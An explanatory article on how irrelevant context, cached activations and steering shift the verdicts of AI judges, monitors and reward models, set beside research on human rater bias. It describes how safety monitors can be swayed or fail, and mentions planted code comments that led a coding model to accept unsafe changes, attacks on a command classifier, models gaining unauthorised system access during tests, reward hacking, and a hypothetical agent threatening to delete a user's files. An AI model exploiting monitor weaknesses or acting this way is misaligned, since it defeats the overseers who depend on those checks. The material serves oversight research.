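# Internal State Contamination in AI Judges and Monitors

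## How AI judges, monitors and reward models work

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates another model's output. Most judges are large language models, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer can turn one into a judge by giving it written instructions and something to assess. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, stop AI agents in the middle of a task, and train new models. Internal state contamination occurs when something irrelevant to the case changes a judge's internal computation and so shifts its verdict. For example, an angry message earlier in the prompt or a run of bad work that the judge has just scored might do this.

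### Why people hand evaluation to models

Developers use AI judges and monitors largely because there is too much material for people to review. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described one large search in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for further cases. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working full-time would need more than 75 years to review the flagged transcripts.

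Single transcripts have grown too. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), on the order of a hundred novels.

People also check badly when they have to check often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve individual commands, and they approved 97% of these requests. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.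 Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. People clicking through routine prompts are also a weak baseline, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

Some work is too hard for most people to assess, however much time they have. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check directly. AI judges are a main part of most of these methods.

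### Judge, monitor and reward model

"Judge" is the general term for any model that scores, compares or flags another model's output. A judge may grade answers on a benchmark, pick the better of two essays, or label what an agent was doing at each stage of a long transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, uses judges for this last task. *Transect* (2026), its post introducing a tool built by Pilditch and colleagues, warns that such judgements can be wrong or misleading, so the tool links each label to the passage it is based on.

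A monitor is a judge that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm or blocks an action. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to watch another as typical. The research behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), notes that the monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect. For example, the classifier in Claude Code checks each command or other tool call as the agent proposes it, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Other monitors read transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both arrangements for the company's internal use of its models, along with reviews of proposed code changes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier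 model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of checks, starting with one that reads the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ending with a human response.

A reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train another model. Developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer is better, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then train a second model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic mentions updating its reward models during training as one way to address harmful outputs found in its evaluations. An error in a monitor may let through one bad action, but an error in a reward model can recur at every training step, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

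The discussion below uses the example of a company that lets a coding agent fix bugs in its software. Whenever the agent proposes a patch (a set of changes to the code), a monitor receives the patch and a rubric and returns a risk score from 0 to 10. The company's software blocks every patch that scores above 6 and sends it to an engineer.

The set-up resembles published ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) took real programming tasks and planted code comments, disguised as maintainers' notes, that suggested unsafe changes such as insecure shell commands. They kept the patches in which a coding model had followed this advice, and asked models either to rate the security risk or to say whether the patch should go through. Because they knew every patch followed unsafe advice, they could tell when a monitor was too lenient. The rubric could follow the 0–10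 scale that Anthropic used to grade flagged Claude Code sessions, which gave 10 for leaking a company's entire source code, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 0 for overwriting a scratch file.

### From the prompt to the score

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, s = M(x). The input x is a prompt template with the case filled in, and the output s is a score, from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments. In the running example, the template contains the rubric and an instruction to answer with one number. The case is the patch and any surrounding material the company includes.

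A monitor often needs context to tell a harmless action from a harmful one. When the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the Claude Code classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But adding context can also introduce irrelevant information.

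Software first splits the prompt into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These numbers, and all the numbers the model computes from them, are its activations. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the existing vector, producing a running sum called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that Xu and colleagues used for much of their work, has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position.

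At the last position in the prompt, the vector can include information from the whole prompt. The model converts this vector into a probability for each possible next token. Suppose the monitor gives a probability of 0.6 to "7", 0.3 to "6" and 0.1 to "8". If the software takes the most likely token, the patch scores 7 and the company blocks it. Now suppose an irrelevant sentence in the prompt changes the vector slightly, so that "6" rises to 0.5 and "7" falls to 0.4. The score becomes 6 and the company allows the patch. Some developers instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, the average would fall only from 6.8 to 6.6, and the company would block the patch both times. Whether the same internal change alters the decision can therefore depend on how the software calculates the score.

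A reward model usually produces a single score instead of a probability for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each number in the final vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a number. Each word of that reasoning becomes part of the context for the next word, so an early shift can grow into a different line of argument. Xu and colleagues avoided this complication by having their judges answer without written reasoning in the default setting. They recorded the vector at the final token at every layer.

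### What can reach a fresh call

Each fresh call to a judge uses the same weights, the numbers fixed during training, and has no memory of earlier calls. If a monitor blocked ten patches this morning, a new call to review an eleventh has no record of those decisions. Two fresh calls on the same patch may still differ a little because software often picks the output at random according to the model's probabilities, so experimenters repeat their measurements. An outside influence can reach a fresh call in only a few ways.

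The most common route for contamination is the context, the text that the judge receives. Products that seem to remember a user often work by inserting saved notes into the prompt. A company also opens this route, perhaps unintentionally, when it passes the monitor a whole conversation that includes earlier patches and verdicts. This is ordinary practice. The launch documentation quoted in Willison (2026), *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a separate model that reviews the conversation before each action. Khullar and colleagues compared a monitor that received a patch in a new context with one that received the identical patch as a follow-up, in the conversation where the patch already appeared as the model's own work.

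Another route is the KV cache, which stores the vectors, called keys and values, that the model computes for every token at every layer during attention. To process a later token, the model compares that token's query, a third vector, with the earlier keys. It then takes a weighted mixture of the earlier values, with the most weight on those whose keys best match the query. Because earlier tokens can't draw on later ones, their keys and values stay the same as new text arrives. Storing them avoids recomputing them for each new token.

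Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, used the cache for oversight at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude briefly assesses whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the cache. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, which can itself be wrong. Unlike a judge in a fresh call, Claude bases its verdict on everything it computed while taking part in the conversation.

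Reusing a cache adds no information by itself, because the same model rereading the same text would compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding. The cache can influence the model separately from the visible text when the two no longer match. For example, software might delete an angry message from a conversation but keep the stored keys and values of the sentences that followed it. Those sentences look neutral, but the model computed their keys and values while the angry message was still there. This kind of influence travels through the hidden-state channel, rather than the text channel of visible words.

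Someone with access to the model can also change its activations directly while it runs. Training can change the weights, which alters the judge for every later case, whatever the prompt contains.

### Steering and probes

Steering is the usual form of direct intervention. A researcher chooses a vector v, adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at some layer, and lets the remaining layers run as normal:

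h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original vector, h′ is the changed one, and α sets the strength. To find v, Xu and colleagues gave a judge the same answer in two versions, one plain and one with an irrelevant cue, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked it. They summarised the differences between the two sets of activations in a single direction. A positive α pushes a plain case towards the state that the cue would have produced, and a negative α pushes a cued case back. Because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model's output, they compared their vectors with random ones of the same length as a control. They tested the scoring behaviour of seven models, but ran this part of the work on three open models because it required access to activations.

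A probe reads activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector, that a researcher trains on labeled examples. In the running example, an engineer could record the monitor's activations on a thousand patches, half of them with an angry message in the prompt, and fit the weights that best separate the two halves. Laboratories already use probes to monitor agents. Probes form the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, and *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a reward. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it to reach its verdict, which steering can test.

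### Measuring a shift and measuring accuracy

Cohen's d measures the size of a shift as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the monitor's risk scores average 5 for patches alone and 4 when a cheerful message comes first, with a standard deviation of 2 in both conditions, then d = (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, this medium shift cuts the share of patches above the threshold of 6 from about 31% to about 16%.

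The raw numbers are still useful. If a monitor gives almost every patch a 3, its scores might have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a shift of 0.1 points would then also give a d of 0.5 without changing any decisions. Some researchers who score the same cases twice divide by the standard deviation of the differences instead, which often gives a larger d, so values from differently designed experiments may not be comparable.

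AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous patch gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two dangerous patches score 8 and 5, and three safe ones score 2, 4 and 6, the dangerous patch scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In a related task, Khullar and colleagues had models rate whether a patch was correct and used software tests to determine the right answers. They measured an AUROC of 0.99 when the judge saw the patch in a new context.

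AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fail to reveal contamination. If an irrelevant message lowers all five scores by two points, the order does not change and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the dangerous patch's score falls from 8 to 6, and the company's software lets it through.

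## What it means for a judge's internal state to be contaminated

The definition of contamination turns on the criterion, which is whatever the judge has to assess, such as the security risk of a patch. To measure how far a verdict shifts, an experimenter gives the judge the same case x in two contexts, c and c′, which differ only in matter irrelevant to the criterion, and subtracts one average score from the other:

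shift = E[s | x, c] − E[s | x, c′]

Here E[s | x, c] is the average score for case x over many runs in context c. Suppose the company's monitor scores one patch twenty times after a neutral message, averaging 6.8, and twenty times after an angry message about a late invoice, averaging 5.9. The shift of −0.9 points puts the patch's average score below the company's threshold of 6.

Xu and colleagues use a similar definition, calling a judge unbiased if its expected score stays the same under any change that preserves an answer's facts and logic. Their changes apply to the answer or to a note attached to it. The version with contexts also covers material outside the case, such as an earlier conversation.

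An average over many cases can hide shifts in individual scores. If the angry message raises half of the monitor's scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average shift is zero, although every score has moved. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) avoids this by squaring the changes, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which would give 1 here. It compares "neighbouring" contexts, which differ in one item, for instance in its formatting, but in nothing that bears on the rubric.

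### Noise, severity, incompetence and relevant context

Random noise between runs averages out with enough repetitions, but it can look like a shift when an experimenter compares single scores. It also inflates any measure based on squared changes, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Feuer and colleagues therefore measured the noise separately by running each judge five times on the same material.

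Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than other raters. If a judge marks every essay one point too low in every context, the missing point cancels out when scores from one context are subtracted from scores in another. But severity and contamination can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a developer leaves an irrelevant sentence in the judge's standing instructions and it lowers every score, the judge will look severe until someone removes the sentence.

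A monitor that overlooks the same security flaw in both contexts is incompetent, but its shift is zero. Feuer and colleagues compare a judge's verdict with the one it would have given without the bias, and they point out that this ideal verdict need not be correct. Contamination can even push a verdict towards the truth if the judge would otherwise have been wrong. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports susceptibility to 12 biases separately from accuracy on unaltered material, and finds that even strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them.

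Context can also change a verdict for good reason. When Anthropic told its classifier whether a code repository was public, it gave the classifier evidence about the risk of an action. According to *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (Kaye, 2015), the US National Commission on Forensic Science treats information as irrelevant if it does not help a laboratory analyst draw conclusions from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. A suspect's confession, for example, is evidence of guilt, but it is irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner, whose task is to compare the ridges in two prints. An AI judge's rubric has to define which information is relevant to the task. An author's job title may be relevant to whether a patch needs a second reviewer but irrelevant to whether the code is correct.

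### Whether the term means more than "bias"

Every output of a neural network depends on its activations, so if an angry message or a misplaced comma lowers a judge's score, it must do so by changing the activations. A critic could therefore object that "contamination of the internal state" is only a longer name for bias.

The premise is correct, and a shifted score alone does not justify the longer name. The term gains content when an effect passes three tests:

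- Verdict test: the average score moves when only irrelevant matter changes.
- Direction test: the irrelevant matter moves the activations in a consistent direction from one case to the next.
- Intervention test: a researcher changes the activations directly, leaves the text alone, and the verdict moves.

An effect can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ten angry messages might all lower a monitor's scores while pushing its activations in ten unrelated directions, leaving no common state for a probe to find. Activations can also shift without changing the score. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to tell plain cases from negatively cued ones. It reached an AUROC of about 0.97 and worked even where the judge's score had not changed. In their open models, they also found scoring biases that pass all three tests, with steering moving scores both up and down. They conclude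 only that the internal change is enough to shift a score, since a judge might normally reach the same biased score in another way.

The intervention test has other limits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that steering can give evidence of causation without revealing the whole mechanism. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steered activations almost surely match no state that any prompt could produce. A researcher who steers a judge towards "anger" may therefore put it in a state that no angry message would produce.

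A state that is close to an exact match might have the same effect, though. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that under certain conditions, steering one existing token gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. Their proof covers a single layer and holds the surrounding activations fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. They also found that steering over a short span, sometimes just one token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout a response. A brief disturbance can evidently affect a model's behavior long after the disturbance ends, although the text written in the meantime may carry part of the effect.

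Researchers can make the test more realistic by scaling the steering vector to the size of the change in activations that a real difference between prompts produces. They can also use patching, which means replacing an activation with one recorded under another prompt. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes both methods. For example, researchers could record a judge's activations after an angry message and insert them into a run that began with a neutral message.

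### Separating the text channel from the hidden-state channel

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied AI welfare by asking whether language models act on internal states with positive or negative valence (roughly, states that resemble feeling good or bad). They designed experiments to separate the text channel (the visible words) from the hidden-state channel (the stored activations).

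The researchers first built a steering vector for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote short first-person passages depicting states such as contentment, relief, frustration and dread. The researchers ran the passages through each model, recorded activations at its middle layer, and subtracted the average for the negative passages from the average for the positive ones. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral passages. They generally set the full dose at the strongest steering that still let the model write coherently.

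In each session, the model encountered two zones with meaningless labels, such as Zone N1 and Zone W6. It visited each zone six times, and each time the researchers prompted it for a few sentences about its present experience there. They steered the model during the turns about one zone but not the other. Then they switched steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. In one session with negative steering, OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, described Zone N1 as terrifying and Zone W6 as lively, and chose W6.

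Berg and Kaiser measured the strength of a preference by the choice margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(unsteered zone)

Here p is the probability the model gives each zone's label. A margin of zero means the two labels are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of the steered zone by about 2.7.

The model might have been responding only to its own gloomy description of N1. To measure that effect, the researchers had the model reprocess the finished transcript from the start without steering, which produced a new cache for the same words. The margin under this new cache gives the text channel. The original cache still held keys and values computed during steering, so subtracting the new cache's margin from the original cache's margin gives the hidden-state channel. In 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the effects of both channels grew more positive as the steering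 did.

This comparison still relied on text that the model had written under steering, so the hidden state may have mattered only because it matched the mood of the words. In the fixed-text design, the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. The researchers then had it process the finished text again, steering it only at the tokens in one zone's turns. Every version of a session had the same words, and steering was off when the model chose.

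In one such session, the margin in favour of Zone W6 rose from 1.78 without steering to 3.53 with full positive steering on that zone, so the odds rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model chose W6 both times, so the hidden state strengthened a preference without changing the decision.

Five of the seven open-weight models showed a robust hidden-state effect in the fixed-text design, but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did not. When the model had written the text under steering, the pattern held in only four of the seven.

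Several controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the cache would have had the same effect. For OLMo-2-32B, random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In the five models with a valence effect, vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow moved choices less than valence did. When the final question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Most of the models could still repeat an earlier description almost word for word, so the steering had not simply garbled their record of the text.

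To find out when the effect appears in training, Berg and Kaiser then compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B, using the same transcripts and steering vector. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which has learned only to predict text. It was still fairly small after training on example answers, and almost reached its final size after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yet the valence direction hardly changed. Vectors built separately at each stage had a cosine similarity above 0.995, where 1 means that they point the same way. The base model thus already represented valence but barely used it to choose, which the intervention test can detect but the direction test can't.

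The induced state mostly attached to the zone, regardless of who had visited it. When the researchers attributed the visits to a person called Maya and steered the model during them, the model's own choice of zone shifted about as much as when it had made the visits itself. The ratio of the two effects was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested, though it varied more with other wordings of the question. When the model and Maya both made visits in the same conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more. The model also predicted that a person called Sam, who had visited neither zone, would prefer the more positively steered one. The induced state therefore looks more like a positive or negative association with a place than a general mood.

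The experiments tested choices between zones, not judging. The model had no rubric, and neither zone was correct. The choice margin also cancels out anything that affects both zones equally. If judging works in a similar way, a state present while a judge reads one of two essays might help or hurt that essay in the comparison. But we can't tell from these results whether an angry message would lower the score of a single patch, because there is no second option to compare it with.

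In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found separate evidence for a hidden-state channel. They injected a concept, such as cats or death, into a model's KV cache, then removed the steering before asking whether anything had been injected. The injection still shifted the model's answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might notice an injection, the model identified it 39.9% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

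Most injections still go unreported, so asking a judge whether something has affected it is a poor substitute for testing it. Berg and Kaiser found a similar gap between words and behaviour when they gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with about 7% under random steering. In one of those turns, it also wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences.

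### Hard cases

The worked examples in a judge's prompt are relevant because they show how to apply the criterion, but the proportion that end in acceptance usually isn't. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied that proportion while a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. On the same 200 answers from one dataset, the judge accepted about 55% when two of its four examples were acceptances and 86% when three were. Human annotators accepted 56.5%. With only one acceptance in the examples, the judge accepted 58%, so having fewer acceptances didn't lower the rate. A second dataset showed the same pattern.

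Under the definition, the jump is a shift caused by irrelevant material, with some qualifications. Only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types, although runs with a single example pointed in the same direction. The proportion of accepted examples could also be relevant evidence if they were sampled at random. If a company picks precedents at random from its recent patches and most of them were safe, the next patch is probably safe too. Here the developer chose the examples, so the proportion carries no such information, and it would be irrelevant anyway under a rubric that covers only whether two answers match. Ahmad and colleagues measured verdicts and not activations, so their result meets the verdict test but doesn't settle the other two.

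A disturbing transcript is harder to classify. Suppose the company's coding agent threatens to delete a user's files unless the user approves a patch. The monitor should raise its risk score, because the threat is evidence of what the agent might do. Now suppose the agent maintains software for a crisis line, and its transcript is disturbing because it contains messages from people in distress, which have no bearing on whether a patch is safe.

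The same words can also be both evidence and a source of distress. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track the emotion present at each point in a conversation, so a monitor reading an agent's threat could respond to its emotion as well as its evidence. An experimenter could restate the threat in flat language and compare the monitor's scores. If the new version preserved all the evidence, any difference would count as contamination. But the wording of a threat is part of the evidence of how serious it is, so flattening the language could remove evidence too.

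A company might welcome some contamination. If disturbing transcripts contain sabotage more often than others do, a monitor that rates all of them as more suspicious may catch more sabotage. Forensic scientists have had a similar argument. One review held that irrelevant context may sometimes help examiners. In *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Thompson (2020) objected that the reviewers had not defined relevance properly, and defended the Commission's definition as a clear line between what examiners should and should not consider.

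Kaye accepts that irrelevant information might in theory make an analyst's conclusion more accurate, but argues that the analyst should not then be drawing that conclusion. The analyst's job is to report the strength of the physical evidence. If other information influences the report, a court can't weigh the report properly without knowing what that information was, and a validation study can't establish how well the method itself works.

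This reasoning also applies to a monitor whose score feeds into other software. If the company already sends every transcript with violent language to an engineer, a monitor that raises its score for the same language counts it twice. A company that wants tone to matter can put it in the rubric. Kaye notes that the Commission took no position on relevant information that is also likely to cause bias. The threatening agent's transcript is an example, and the monitor would have nothing to assess without it.

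The company can safely store the activations for its rubric once and reuse them for every patch, as long as all the text up to the end of the rubric is identical. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a riskier shortcut. A judge had to choose the best of four candidate answers written by other copies of the model. To save computation, the software stitched together the keys and values those copies had computed while writing, instead of having the judge process the answers again, and left the visible text unchanged.

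In one setting on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge questions, a judge with a stitched cache selected the same candidate as a judge with a fresh cache only 26% of the time, about what random choice among four candidates would give. Partly correcting the stitched vectors raised the agreement to 58%. The judge's final answers were then 47% accurate, close to the 49% with a fresh cache, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the changed selections.

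The problem arises because each answer's stored vectors were computed without the judge's full set of candidate answers in context. When Liang and colleagues computed a fresh cache but prevented the candidates from attending to one another, agreement fell to 22% in the same setting.

The stitched cache changed verdicts while the case, the rubric and the words stayed the same, so it acted through the hidden-state channel. Whether it counts as contamination in the stricter sense depends on the direction test. The judge's attention to later candidates became weaker and more erratic, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether its choices consistently favored or disfavored any kind of answer. If there was no such pattern, the shortcut made the comparison less reliable without biasing it, and a probe would have no consistent state to detect. The experiments covered models of up to 14 billion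 parameters, so the size of the effect in larger judges is unknown.

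## What research on human raters found about mood, order and halo

Psychologists studied irrelevant influences on judgment long before language models were used as judges. Much of their work concerns performance appraisal, in which supervisors score employees, and educational measurement, in which examiners mark essays. Their research provides names and measures for the errors raters make. It also includes some famous findings about judges in court, several of which look much weaker now than when they were published.

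### Names for rater effects

Leniency, the opposite of severity, is a steady tendency to score higher than other raters. A rater who shows central tendency keeps to the middle of the scale, so an excellent essay might get a 6 out of 10 and a terrible one a 4. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time, as when an examiner marks more harshly in the second week than in the first. Neighbouring cases can also affect a score. An average essay that follows a brilliant one may get a lower mark, which is called contrast, or a higher mark, which is called assimilation.

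Researchers need to know what the scores should have been to measure these effects properly. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes*, notes that leniency usually means an average above the midpoint of the scale. By that measure, a supervisor who correctly gives an excellent team high scores looks lenient. Some researchers therefore film scripted performances at planned levels of quality and have experts study and rate the tapes. The experts' average ratings serve as "true scores".

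True scores matter most for halo, the spread of one overall impression into scores that should be separate. A supervisor impressed by an employee's punctuality might also mark up the employee's writing. The usual sign of halo is a high correlation between scores on different dimensions, but the qualities themselves may really go together. The correlation between the true scores is the true halo, and the difference is the halo error:

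halo error = observed correlation − true correlation

If a code reviewer's scores for security and readability correlate at 0.8 across many patches, and experts' scores correlate at 0.6, the halo error is 0.2. A reviewer whose scores correlate at only 0.4 has a halo error of −0.2 and separates the two qualities more than the code warrants. With more than two dimensions, researchers average the correlations over all pairs. Illusory halo, the excess over true halo, can come from beliefs about which traits belong together. A supervisor who can't remember how an employee handled a conflict may assume that a friendly person handled it well.

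Tallarigo also used four measures of accuracy devised by the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Elevation compares a rater's overall average with the true average. Differential elevation measures how well the rater ranks employees overall, and stereotype accuracy measures how well the rater ranks the dimensions. Differential accuracy measures how well the rater tells employees apart on each dimension. A supervisor who scores everyone exactly one point too low does badly only on elevation.

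In Tallarigo's laboratory study, raters with more observed halo were more accurate on three measures and less accurate only on differential elevation. Tallarigo concluded that measures of rater "error" don't always indicate inaccuracy, and that researchers also need to consider true halo, the real correlation between the qualities being rated. An AI judge that gives similar scores for correctness and clarity may therefore be right to do so.

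### How far supervisors agree

Even in ordinary conditions, human raters agree only moderately. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) found 0.65 across 132 independent samples. The figure was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others, and the paper advises against using one average for all jobs. Its new weighting method also keeps the largest studies from dominating, so the rise from 0.52 may not mean that supervisors have become better raters.

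In the standard model, each rating is a shared true score plus independent error. A correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings then means that error accounts for about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings. The shared part may also be inaccurate, since two supervisors with the same prejudice will agree. Both problems affect anyone who uses human scores to check an AI judge.

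### Stress, mood and liking

*The Effects of Rater Stress on Performance Rating Accuracy* (Powell, Shaw and Fisher, 1987) tested two theories about how an unpleasant state changes ratings. The psychic cost hypothesis is that stress uses up attention, so raters rely on one overall impression and show more halo. The frustration-mood hypothesis is that irritated raters notice and remember more of what went wrong, so they rate more severely.

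An earlier experiment by Srinivas and Motowidlo supported only the first theory. Participants watched a video of a subordinate and rated the subordinate's performance, and some also did stressful simulated office paperwork. The stressed raters varied their scores less across dimensions, a sign of halo, but were no more severe. The effect appeared only when the paperwork came between watching and rating. However, that group waited at least an hour before rating, while the others waited less than ten minutes, so fading memory could explain the difference.

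Powell and colleagues had 84 students spend 35 minutes on either routine paperwork or a harder version with a deadline and frequent interruptions. The students did this before or after watching an eight-minute tape of a manager conducting an appraisal interview. The researchers added a filler task so that every student waited about 50 minutes. The students then scored the manager from 1 to 7 on seven dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with expert ratings. The harder version caused stress. Students who did it had an average pulse of 78 beats a minute afterwards, compared with 67 in the other group, and reported more anxiety and hostility.

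Contrary to both predictions, the stressed students showed no more halo or severity than the others. Across the whole sample, anxious students tended to be slightly more lenient. But the stressed students were less accurate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.6. Their scores typically missed the expert score by around 2.0 points per dimension, compared with 1.8 for the others. The extra errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average, so an experimenter who looked only at average scores would have missed the effect of stress.

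Mood has produced less consistent results. Sinclair (1988), in *Mood, categorization breadth, and performance appraisal*, varied raters' moods and the order in which they received information, and found that raters in a low mood showed less halo and were more accurate than elated raters. This is compatible with the finding that stress reduces accuracy, because stress and sadness are different states. The paperwork in Powell and colleagues' experiment raised anxiety and hostility without raising depression. A researcher who tests an AI judge with "negative emotion" in general could therefore mix conditions with opposite effects.

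In *An Examination of the Influence of Affective State*, Couture expected people's mood while observing to affect which behaviours they remembered, and their mood while rating to affect how favourably they judged them. Four studies, using films or false feedback to change people's moods, found none of the predicted effects. Couture discusses how difficult it is to manipulate mood, and weak manipulations might explain the null results.

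Liking is a longer-lasting attitude toward a particular person. Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) found a correlation of 0.77 between liking and performance ratings in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Rater Liking and Performance Ratings*. This may reflect a large bias, if supervisors give higher ratings to people because they like them, or it may largely reflect performance, if supervisors like people because they do good work. Workplace correlations can't separate these explanations. To do that, an experimenter would have to hold performance fixed, for instance by showing every rater the same tape, and change only how much the raters like the person in it.

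### The hungry judge

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) makes the best-known claim about incidental states in judging. It analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, made by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then increasingly choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and had longer written verdicts.

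Advocates of automated decision tools often cite this study by Danziger and colleagues because software doesn't get hungry. But the researchers couldn't separate the effect of food from that of rest or a better mood with their data. When they included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in one analysis, only the number of cases had a significant effect.

The conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that lawyers' arrival times determined the order, and that judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The decline remained after they controlled for factors such as previous imprisonment and the severity of the crime. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely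 to get parole, usually went last in each session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was still as large.

Glöckner then simulated a judge who never makes a biased decision. The simulation had 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% ended in approval. Approvals took longer than refusals by the same margin as in the real data. The judge worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes and took a break early if the next case would run past that limit.

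With five minutes left, only 12% of the approvals were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the refusals. The share of approvals among the cases that fit was therefore:

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

Postponing cases that are more likely to be approved can lower the approval rate near a break from 36% to about 13% without changing any verdict. Those cases then come first in the next session and raise its starting rate.

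This simulated judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues maintained that the judges knew no details in advance. But they had left the last 5% of each session's cases out of their main graph. Approvals tend to take longer, and long cases are more likely to run into the time limit and come last, so this removed more approvals than refusals. When Glöckner combined that omission with a slight correlation between successive verdicts, approvals fell by about 15 percentage points even if the simulated judge couldn't estimate the length of the next case.

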